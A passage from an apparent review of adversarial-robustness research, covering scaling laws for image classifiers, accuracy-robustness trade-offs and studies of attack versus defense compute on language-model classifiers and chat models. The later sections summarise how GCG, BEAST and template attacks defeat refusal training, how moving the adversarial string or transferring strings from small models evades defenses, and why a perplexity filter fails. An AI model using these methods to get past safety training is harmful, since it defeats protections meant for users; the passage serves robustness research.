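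Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that the published methods were brittle, but shorter training may also have contributed to the attempted copy's lower score. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) first reported the 63.58% result. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that this network trained for 800 epochs, twice as long as the copy. Yet Pang and colleagues' own networks trained for only 400 epochs, the same as the copy, and did much better, reaching 63.35% to 63.74% with a million generated images and a different loss.

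The 320 runs also used at most a million generated images, whereas *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports 66.10% robust accuracy with 100 million. The exponent of 0.01 therefore describes how robustness improves with compute when the amount of data hardly grows. In the ImageNet runs of Wang and colleagues, where the data grew too, the same formula gives an exponent of about 0.06 between the smallest and largest runs. A larger CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues also accounted for the quality of the generated images.

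The formula is also weak because it puts no ceiling on accuracy. If robust error, rather than robust accuracy, follows a power law through the two ends of the same curve, the error exponent is about 0.014, and cutting the error from 40% to 10% takes about 10⁴² times the compute. These two reasonable formulas differ by a factor of 10²⁴, so neither gives a usable forecast, though both imply that this recipe would not reach 90% robust accuracy through compute alone.

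Debenedetti and colleagues contrast their exponent with the much higher ones reported for ordinary training, but they didn't fit a scaling law to clean accuracy in their own runs. Accuracy exponents are also a poor basis for this comparison, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If clean accuracy rose from 95% to 99% over a hundredfold increase in compute, its exponent would be only 0.009, even though clean error had fallen by four-fifths. Robust accuracy rose slowly in the study, but we can't tell from these results whether the gap between clean and robust performance widened.

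Finally, the researchers trained each combination only once and gave no confidence intervals. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of compute, since training the largest network took more than 16 days on four GPUs.

### A formula that can bend

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

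Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is a measure of scale. The formula joins several power laws at bends, which Caballero and colleagues call breaks. For each break, d is the position, c is the change in slope and f is how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law plus an irreducible term, a.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting the results of larger ones. For robustness, they used the ImageNet experiment in which Xie and Yuille varied network depth. They fitted the error under a 20-step attack as a function of the compute used in one forward pass, and the curve accurately predicted the error of networks left out of the fit.

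This is evidence that robustness can improve predictably with network size, at least over a short range and with a fixed dataset, but it is weak evidence about much larger scales. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, and runs far below a break provide almost no information about where it will occur. The slow rise on CIFAR-10 could therefore still steepen at larger scale.

### The argument that robustness and accuracy conflict

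A shallow slope could just reflect poor training methods. A more fundamental argument for pessimism is that accuracy and robustness conflict, so a classifier of any size must give up some of one to gain the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gave an early sign of this when it compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones could usually be fooled by smaller changes to an image.

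Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which the conflict is provable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1, where η is small.

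A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of many is very reliable. With d weak features, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. For 10,000 weak features, an η of 0.03 is enough.

The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06 in this example. That is far too little to flip the strong feature, but enough to move the mean of every weak feature from η·y to −η·y. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong label, and a classifier that relies on it falls below 1% accuracy.

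No cleverer classifier can escape this. In 5% of unmodified examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these conflicts wrong, so it must side with the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. The attack turns the other 95% of examples into conflicts that look exactly the same, except that the strong feature is now right. The classifier still sides with the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

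robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. Neither more data nor a larger network changes the bound, because the conflict is a property of the task.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of real image datasets. With few images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. With larger training sets, the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. This suggests that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training can grow with data.

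### Replies to the conflict argument

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that real image classes, unlike the classes in this task, do not overlap. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 of the 255 color levels, while the usual attack changes each color value by at most 8 levels. Three other datasets were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

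They then proved that separation makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose that images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves a cat image by less than r, it is still less than r from a cat image and more than r from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

This classifier needs to know every possible image of every class, so the proof shows only that a robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues blamed the remaining gap on poor generalization to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 43.5% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of their best TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%.

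*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also traces the conflict to limited data. It proves that, for linear regression without noise, robust self-training removes the conflict. In this method, an ordinary model labels extra inputs and a robust model then trains on them.

Pang and colleagues blamed the definition of robust error. Adversarial training pushes a model to give the same output everywhere within ε of an image, even if the true label probabilities change within that region. A model that output the exact true probabilities would therefore not be optimal under this objective. They proposed comparing the model's output at each altered image with the true probabilities at that same image, which removes the conflict from the objective.

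Their reply is hard to combine with that of Yang and colleagues. If classes are so far apart that the true label never changes within ε, the two definitions of robust error agree, so redefining it does not help. The new definition matters for ambiguous images near the border between classes.

### A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

The replies weaken the claim that a conflict is inevitable, but robustness may still require too much data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from a realistic amount of data.

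For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, the construction uses 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. An ordinary learner predicts the label from that sign and is always right. An attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the table. A classifier with the whole table would score 100% under attack, but the training set reveals at most 1.2% of the entries. The learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%.

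CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. Small perturbations can erase signals this faint, so a robust network can't depend on them. Prach and Lampert then kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones, and removed those in between. Ordinary training still reached 86%, but robust training reached only 35%.

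They also measured the effects of data and compute separately, using networks whose robustness to small ℓ2 changes can be proved. Doubling the number of training images while holding compute fixed added about 5 points of certified accuracy (the share of images that are correctly classified and provably robust). Extra compute on the same images helped much less, and its benefit leveled off. The networks could already fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so capacity was not the bottleneck. These results support pessimism about scaling compute alone, but also some optimism about adding data.

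Prach and Lampert take human vision as evidence that accurate and robust classification is possible, although people also mislabel some attacked images.

### Perceptual manifolds

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains the gap geometrically. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" can include images that look like pure noise to people.

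To sample from this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make the network more confident in the chosen class, stopping when it passes 90%. They estimate the dimension of the set from many such samples. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

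The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In a high-dimensional set, the two distances are almost equal. This method underestimates the dimension of such a set unless the number of samples is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

The table shows the participation ratios. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. The full space has one dimension for each color value.

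| Network | Full space | Network's manifold | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | more than 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | more than 135,000 | about 20 |

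Natural CIFAR-10 images have about 20 dimensions by the neighbor-distance method, and the standard network's manifold has at least 500. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently recognize exponentially many images that people would not.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the manifold for a caption was defined as all images whose similarity to that caption is at least 0.6. The manifold for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a matching caption, so the threshold is very strict and the CLIP result describes images unlike any photograph.

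#### From dimension to vulnerability

The proposed link to attacks is that a high-dimensional manifold fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension d and typical radius R, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

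In their simulations with D = 3,072, this distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Even 50 is far more than an attacker can produce by changing every color value by 8/255, which gives a squared distance of only about 3. A manifold also has to be wide as well as high-dimensional to be near most points, because the formula gives D/6 for every d when R is close to zero.

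The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random starting points lay farther from them. ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some samples from them looked like recognizable animals. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and the samples looked like noise.

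#### What the correlation leaves open

The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional manifolds, so the lower dimension could equally be a result of adversarial training. Differences in confidence could also explain the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. A fixed threshold of 90% is therefore much stricter for a robust network, which could lower the measured dimension.

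The measurements of dimension and distance are also not independent confirmations of the theory, because a short distance to the manifold produces a high measured dimension. Each sample starts as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, the finished samples are still almost pure noise, and their participation ratio is automatically close to 3,072.

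Even if robustness requires a low-dimensional manifold, scale may be one way to produce one. Existing methods have reduced the participation ratio from about 3,060 to about 250, and one of the 18 networks comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study. Salvatore and colleagues did not vary model size, data or compute separately, so their results can't show how much of that reduction came from scale or whether more scale would lower the ratio further.

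## The view that attackers gain more from compute than defenders

The power law of Debenedetti and colleagues describes a defender who increases training compute while the attack stays the same, but real attackers can use more compute too. A third view therefore treats robustness as a race in which both sides can add compute and attackers currently gain more from it than defenders. The main evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who measured the compute used by both sides on language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size.

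### Why language models make robustness a contest of budgets

Mądry and colleagues gave PGD more steps and many restarts, and found that an image classifier's accuracy at a fixed ε depends only modestly on how long the attacker searches. Researchers can therefore fix ε, run a standard attack and treat the resulting accuracy as a property of the network.

Text has no equivalent of the perturbation radius used to limit attacks on images. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a long addition may leave it intact. Researchers usually limit which part of the text an attacker can change and how many tokens they can add, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are still about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token endings. Gradients give only rough guidance about which token to swap, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidates. Longer searches keep finding failures that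 shorter ones missed, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much searching the attacker did.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's work factor, a computer security term for the effort needed to break a system, in FLOPs. Counting attempts isn't enough to measure this effort. The paper compares a model that complies with a harmful request immediately with one that gives in on the tenth attempt, and a test that allows ten attempts gives both the same score. Attempts also differ in how much compute they use, because one step of a gradient-based attack can take far more than sending a ready-made prompt.

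Good encryption has a work factor that overwhelmingly favors the defender. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the defender. For language models, the corresponding question is how much harder an attack becomes when the defender doubles the compute used for adversarial training.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of open models. Pythia has ten sizes with similar architectures, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Qwen2.5, which they tested from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, is stronger and more recent, but its developers did not release the training data.

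The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two classes. This removed some parameters, leaving the Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task. The table shows the lowest clean accuracy across the fine-tuning runs at each size.

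| Task | What the model decides | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a movie review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
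| Harmless | In which of two conversations a chatbot is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

A 1,500-fold increase in size raised clean accuracy by less than 10 points on every task. Even the smallest model did well on the first four tasks, and no model reached 75% on the last two, which are harder. Because clean accuracy is similar across sizes, large differences under attack can't simply reflect differences in ability. On Spam, where clean accuracy is close to 100%, the attack success rate nearly equals the robustness gap in points.

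The seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. Accuracy before any attack varied much more on this task, from 55.6% for the smallest model to 98.1% for the largest, so the researchers based their main conclusions on the classifiers.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack that uses gradients to improve the string step by step. BEAST is a black-box attack that builds the string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each input, which makes the attack stronger than searching for one string that works on many inputs.

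### Size without safety training

Before any adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, a ten-step GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the same attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On WordLength, size made no visible difference.

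Qwen2.5 showed a similar split, with larger models somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen2.5 models had already gained some robustness from pretraining on text generated by larger models. On the refusal task, robustness rose steadily with size, probably because these chat models had gone through safety training.

Chance also had a large effect on robustness. In the project's first public account, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), Howe, Zając and colleagues fine-tuned several Pythia checkpoints saved during the last 3% of pretraining. The checkpoints had nearly identical training, but their robustness varied widely. Changing the checkpoint or the random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. The researchers attribute this to the many solutions training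 can reach with similar clean accuracy, only some of which happen to resist attack.

The developers pretrained each Pythia size only once, so this randomness could make one size look unusually weak. The dip on Spam shows that a developer can't count on size alone to improve robustness, but it doesn't prove that size hurts robustness.

### Success rises smoothly with attack compute

The attacker's returns were much more regular. Across model sizes, tasks and attacks, more search produced a higher success rate. Howe and colleagues described the relationship with a straight line on transformed axes:

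log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is attack compute, and a and b are fitted constants. The ratio ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10^a. If a were 1, an attacker with a 1% success rate would reach about 9% with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. The formula is approximately a power law for the success rate when success is rare, and for the failure rate when success is common.

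The formula allows the attack success rate to approach 100%. If it held at every compute budget, an attacker with enough compute would succeed on almost any input, and a defender could only increase the amount required.

To compare models fairly, the researchers divided attack compute by each model's pretraining compute. Doubling a model's size roughly doubles the compute needed for each attack step. It also roughly doubles pretraining compute, because every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens. A given number of attack steps therefore takes the same share of pretraining compute at every Pythia size.

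Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more steps to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number regardless of model size. In both families, attacking a larger model always took more FLOPs, because each step runs a larger network. Larger models usually had a lower a, so extra compute helped the attacker less. But size barely affected a for GCG attacks on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and BEAST gained more from extra compute on larger Pythia models in the Spam task.

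### Adversarial training needs fewer examples but more FLOPs

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples with GCG, added the results to a pool and trained on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. They favored recent attacks and those that caused the highest loss. They also lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps to 64 during training, because the models soon resisted an attack of fixed strength.

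Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The models also remained robust when the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice the maximum in training. On Spam, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute had succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

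Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, unlike on CIFAR-10, where it fell. One likely reason is that an attack on pixels changes the evidence the classifier needs, whereas the email attacker only adds text to the end. The original email remains intact, so a classifier can resist by ignoring the suspicious ending.

Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But the compute per round rose in proportion to model size, faster than the number of rounds fell. If a model ten times larger needs only 40% as many rounds, its adversarial training still takes four times the FLOPs, which is close to the growth that Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated from the same data.

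Which kind of efficiency matters more depends on whether examples or compute is scarcer. Examples are scarcer when people have to write the attacks by hand, which gives larger models a clear advantage. When a program generates the attacks, compute is scarcer, and a smaller model takes less of it to defend.

The training schedule makes it hard to compare models round by round. To limit differences in compute, the researchers gave the smallest Pythia model 60 rounds and the largest only five, and they lengthened the attack search from 8 to 64 steps over each model's rounds. In the fifth round, the largest model therefore trained on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. The largest model may have improved faster per round partly because it trained on stronger attacks. However, in 2024 experiments, Howe and colleagues trained models against ten-step GCG attacks, and larger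 models still improved faster, though none had more than about a billion parameters.

### Robustness to attacks absent from training

A defender rarely knows which attack will come next. Howe and colleagues took models trained against GCG and attacked them with BEAST, a weaker attack. The robustness carried over at every model size, roughly in proportion to what each model had gained against GCG, and size gave no extra advantage.

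Training on a weak attack helped much less against a strong one. Training on random strings cut GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. In 2024 the team had reported that only the larger models benefited, but that test used a GCG attack of ten steps. Results like these can evidently depend on how strong the test attack is.

The researchers also changed the threat model by moving the added string, which all the training attacks had put at the end. When the test attack put it 90% of the way through the text, larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. The size required seemed to depend on the task, since a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model handled the new position on Spam but not on Harmless.

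When the string came at the beginning, robustness did not reliably carry over at any size. This result is less certain than the others because the attack took so much compute that the team ran it with only one random seed. After each change at the start of a text, the model must process almost the whole text again, whereas a change near the end lets the attacker reuse most of the earlier computation.

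One explanation is that the models learned to give less weight to the end of the text. A larger model might generalize this slightly better, which would help against a string near the end but not against one at the start. This is a serious limitation for a defender, because an attacker who can choose the position needs only one that the training missed.

### The slope of attack compute against defense compute

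Howe and colleagues plotted attack compute against defense compute for the Spam task. Defense compute includes searching for attacked examples and training on them. Attack compute is the FLOPs per input needed to reach a 2% success rate, which they estimated by interpolating between attack steps. The low target suits an attacker who can try many emails and needs only a few to get through.

Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve, with points taken at different stages of adversarial training. If a curve is roughly straight, it follows a power law:

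A = k · Dˢ

A is the attack compute needed for 2% success, D is the defense compute, k sets the height of the curve and s is its slope. Doubling D multiplies the required A by 2ˢ. If s is 1, increasing both budgets by the same proportion leaves the success rate at 2%. If both budgets double, the defender gains when s is above 1 and the attacker gains when s is below 1.

The slopes were below 1 at every size studied. If the slope were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 1.41 times the compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time after the defender doubled the training budget. An attacker who also doubled their compute would have some left over. The last column of the table shows how much this extra compute would raise the success rate if *a* in the earlier formula were 1. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements.

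| Both budgets | Attack compute needed for 2% success | Attacker's budget ÷ compute needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1 | 2.0% |
| 2× | 1.41× | 1.41 | 2.8% |
| 4× | 2× | 2 | 3.9% |
| 16× | 4× | 4 | 7.5% |
| 1,024× | 32× | 32 | 39.5% |

This defender has to use four times as much compute to hold the attack success rate at 2% when the attacker's compute doubles, and 10,000 times as much when it grows a hundredfold. Adversarial training still increases the compute an attack needs, but the attack success rate rises unless the defender's compute grows much faster than the attacker's.

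The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. A defender trains the model once to protect every later input, while an attacker has to spend compute on each email. If attacks are expensive enough at the start, they may not be worth the money even after many doublings. However, ten-token attacks on a classifier take little compute compared with training the model.

A new threat model makes the balance worse for the defender. When the attack string appeared 90% of the way through the text, the compute needed for an attack rose even more slowly with defense compute. Robustness did not reliably carry over to strings at the beginning, so extra training against strings at the end would add little or nothing to the compute needed for those attacks.

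### How larger models could reverse the advantage

Howe and colleagues also give the best argument against a permanent advantage for attackers. Each curve describes a model of fixed size, but developers also build larger models. On the Spam plot, the curves for larger models lie higher, so attacks on them take more compute. The researchers argue that if this continues as models and adversarial training grow together, "attack will become more expensive than defense" in the limit of very large models. In the abstract of the published version, they claim only that larger models might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

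A simplified calculation shows how this could happen even though every individual slope is below 1. Both an attack step and a round of adversarial training cost compute in proportion to the number of parameters, N. If R is the number of training rounds and g(N) captures any effect of size on the number of attack steps needed, then

D ∝ N · R

A ∝ N · g(N) · Rˢ

With a slope of 0.5, attacks need ten times as much compute when the defender trains the same model for 100 times as many rounds. If the defender instead uses a model 100 times larger and keeps the number of rounds the same, defense compute also rises 100-fold, but so does the compute for each attack step. If g(N) stays constant, attack and defense compute grow at the same rate. If larger models also require more attack steps, attack compute grows faster than defense compute and the defender gains.

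The forecast therefore depends on whether g(N) keeps rising, and the evidence is mixed. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more steps before adversarial training. The larger models kept this lead during training but did not extend it, since all sizes improved at similar rates. Attacks on undefended Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number of steps, which would give defenders parity rather than an advantage. In the Spam results that inspired the forecast, undefended models became easier to attack as size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

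The argument also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain a larger model, since defense compute covers only adversarial training. Pretraining took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the smallest Pythia model and 2 × 10²² for the largest. A developer who wants a larger model for its abilities would pretrain it anyway, but one who enlarged a spam filter just to make it robust would have to count that compute. More capable models are also more attractive targets, so attackers may be willing to spend more on attacking them.

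### Where the extrapolation is weakest

The Spam curves cover a narrower range than the model sizes suggest. By the published schedule, the first round of adversarial training for the largest Pythia model takes at least five times as much compute as all 60 rounds for the smallest. Their curves therefore don't overlap in defense compute, and comparing them at equal budgets requires extrapolating at least one of them. The largest model's slope comes from only five rounds of training. That model has 11.6 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

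The 2% target adds noise because the researchers evaluated each model on 500 attacked examples, so a 2% success rate corresponds to only about ten emails. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%. Errors of this size affect estimates of a curve's general direction less than estimates of small changes in slope between models, which long-range forecasts depend on.

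A more basic problem is that the compute needed for an attack may not grow with the size of the target model. An attacker can search for a string on a small model and then use it on a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with chat models, strings found on a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded on 15% of harmful requests to a different model with 8 billion. Further search brought little improvement, and the success rate stayed well below 50%. Still, 15% is far above the 2% in the Spam plot, and most of the compute used in the search depended on the small model.

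For attacks that need little compute, the amount needed also rises less with model size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and found that the compute needed for a 50% success rate rose twentyfold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that uses ready-made prompt templates. The second figure probably understates the effect of size, because the totals include a judge model that uses the same compute for either target. But after ten attempts, the templates succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model, down from 99% against the smaller one. An attacker will usually choose the method that works with the least compute, so a steep rise in the compute needed for GCG offers limited protection.

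Better defenses could shift the slope in defenders' favor. Howe and colleagues note that generating training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute, and that methods that directly alter a model's internal signals are more efficient. Developers can also combine adversarial training with separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

Some defenses that take little compute don't help, however. The team tried a filter that flags improbable sequences of words, which adversarial strings often contain. They attacked 21 examples with BEAST and measured the least probable stretch of each text. The attack made that stretch less probable in only two cases, and ordinary texts varied so much that any threshold would have missed many attacks or blocked many legitimate messages.

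## Is model size or training data the limit?

A defender can use compute to train a larger model, to train on more examples, or both. In the AdvXL runs on ImageNet, larger networks gained little until the training set grew with them, but those runs changed several things at once. Researchers have separated the two factors better on CIFAR-10, where networks with hundreds of millions of parameters have only 50,000 labeled training images.

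### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a task can be learnable from a single example and still take many examples to learn robustly. In their Gaussian model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d features:

x = y·θ + noise

The entries of the unknown vector θ are about 1 in size. With d features, the noise in each has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times d^(1/4), so when d is large, the noise can be much larger than the signal in any single feature.

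The learner estimates θ by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results. It uses this estimate as the weights w and classifies a new input x by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. On clean inputs, every feature adds a little evidence, for a total of about d. The noise largely cancels out, so one training example is enough for less than 1% error.

An attacker who can change every feature by ε will push each one against its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After n examples, each weight is off by about σ/√n, and these errors alone let the attacker lower the score by about ε·d·σ/√n. To keep that below the evidence of d, the learner needs n to exceed ε²σ². At the highest noise level this means, up to a constant,

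n ≈ ε²·√d

At a fixed ε, a task with 100 times as many features therefore takes ten times as many examples.

No other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²·√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, no better than guessing. With so little data, the best available estimate of each entry of θ is smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from one class and add it to the other, which leaves the learner no way to tell the classes apart. This bound holds for any network and any amount of compute.

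However, the number of extra examples depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, but one example is again enough for a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values, because rounding erases any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

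They also trained networks on growing subsets of SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. Clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

Even if robust training needs more data, adding some may not narrow the gap in clean test error between robust and ordinary classifiers. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that extra data can widen this gap in Gaussian and binary models like these, and worked out if and when it starts to shrink. According to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), more data can also lower a robust model's clean accuracy. Both results concern much simpler settings than photographs, and on CIFAR-10 extra images have so far raised both clean and robust accuracy.

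### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images long after they have memorized the training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks instead become less robust on test images if training continues too long. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though its loss on attacked training images kept dropping. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on all four datasets they tried. On ImageNet, further training cut a published network's robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

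Stopping training at the best point avoids the damage and lets plain adversarial training match much of the apparent progress since 2017. It reached 57.7% robust accuracy this way, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. The TRADES result also relied on early stopping.

On a fixed set of 50,000 images, wider networks still overfitted when trained for too long, but their best robust accuracy kept rising with width.

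Rice and colleagues then tried the standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, which reached 53.3% with early stopping alone. They penalized large parameters, masked patches of the images and blended pairs of images, but none of these raised the best result by more than half a percentage point. Adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised it to 59.8%.

Theory suggests that memorizing attacked images need not be harmful. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) constructs networks that fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still generalize well under attack. The construction requires good data, well-separated classes and a small enough perturbation. The smoothness of the true classification rule determines how large the network must be. Even under these conditions, some gap remains between robust performance on training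 and test data.

### Unlabeled photographs

Robustness needs few labels, which are often the expensive part of a dataset. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part needs labels. The paper shows that with enough unlabeled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

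*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues) reached similar conclusions the same year. The usual method is robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels the extra images. On RobustBench, Carmon and colleagues' network has 59.5% robust accuracy and Alayrac and colleagues' has 56.0%. Rice and colleagues' network, which is twice as wide but was trained without extra images, has 53.4%.

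### Generated images

In 2021, researchers began generating the extra images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step. These models learn from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so RobustBench lists the resulting classifiers as using no extra data. The table compares results for one architecture, a wide residual network with 267 million parameters, across several training sets. The last two columns are calculated from the leaderboard's figures.

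| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Robust error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% | 28.2 | 2.9 |
| Unlabeled photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 25.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% | 24.3 | 3.1 |
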